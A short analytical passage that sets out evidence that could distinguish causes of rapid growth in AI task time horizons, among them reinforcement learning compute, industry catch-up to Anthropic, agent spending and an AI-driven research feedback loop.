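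If time horizons went back to doubling every seven months, that would support the argument from reinforcement learning, especially if companies disclosed that reinforcement learning had become a large share of their training compute. If time horizons were still doubling in under four months by then, the forum post's forecast would have been wrong.

Anthropic's lead in the rankings offers a way to test the catch-up explanation. If other companies' models also begin to improve at twice the old rate, AI is probably speeding up research across the industry. If Anthropic falls back to the others' pace, its past year was probably exceptional. Tracking spending on agents would help separate the causes further. Continued fast progress after that spending levelled off would point to better models, while a slowdown at the same time would suggest that spending had driven the earlier gains.

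The most useful evidence on the feedback loop would be an experiment, repeated over several generations of models, that measured how much each new model adds to researchers' output. A gain that rose from 9% per ECI point towards 15% would be evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. An industry-wide pause would make most of these comparisons unreliable, because a low score in 2027 could then reflect a decision to stop training rather than a limit on what training could achieve.
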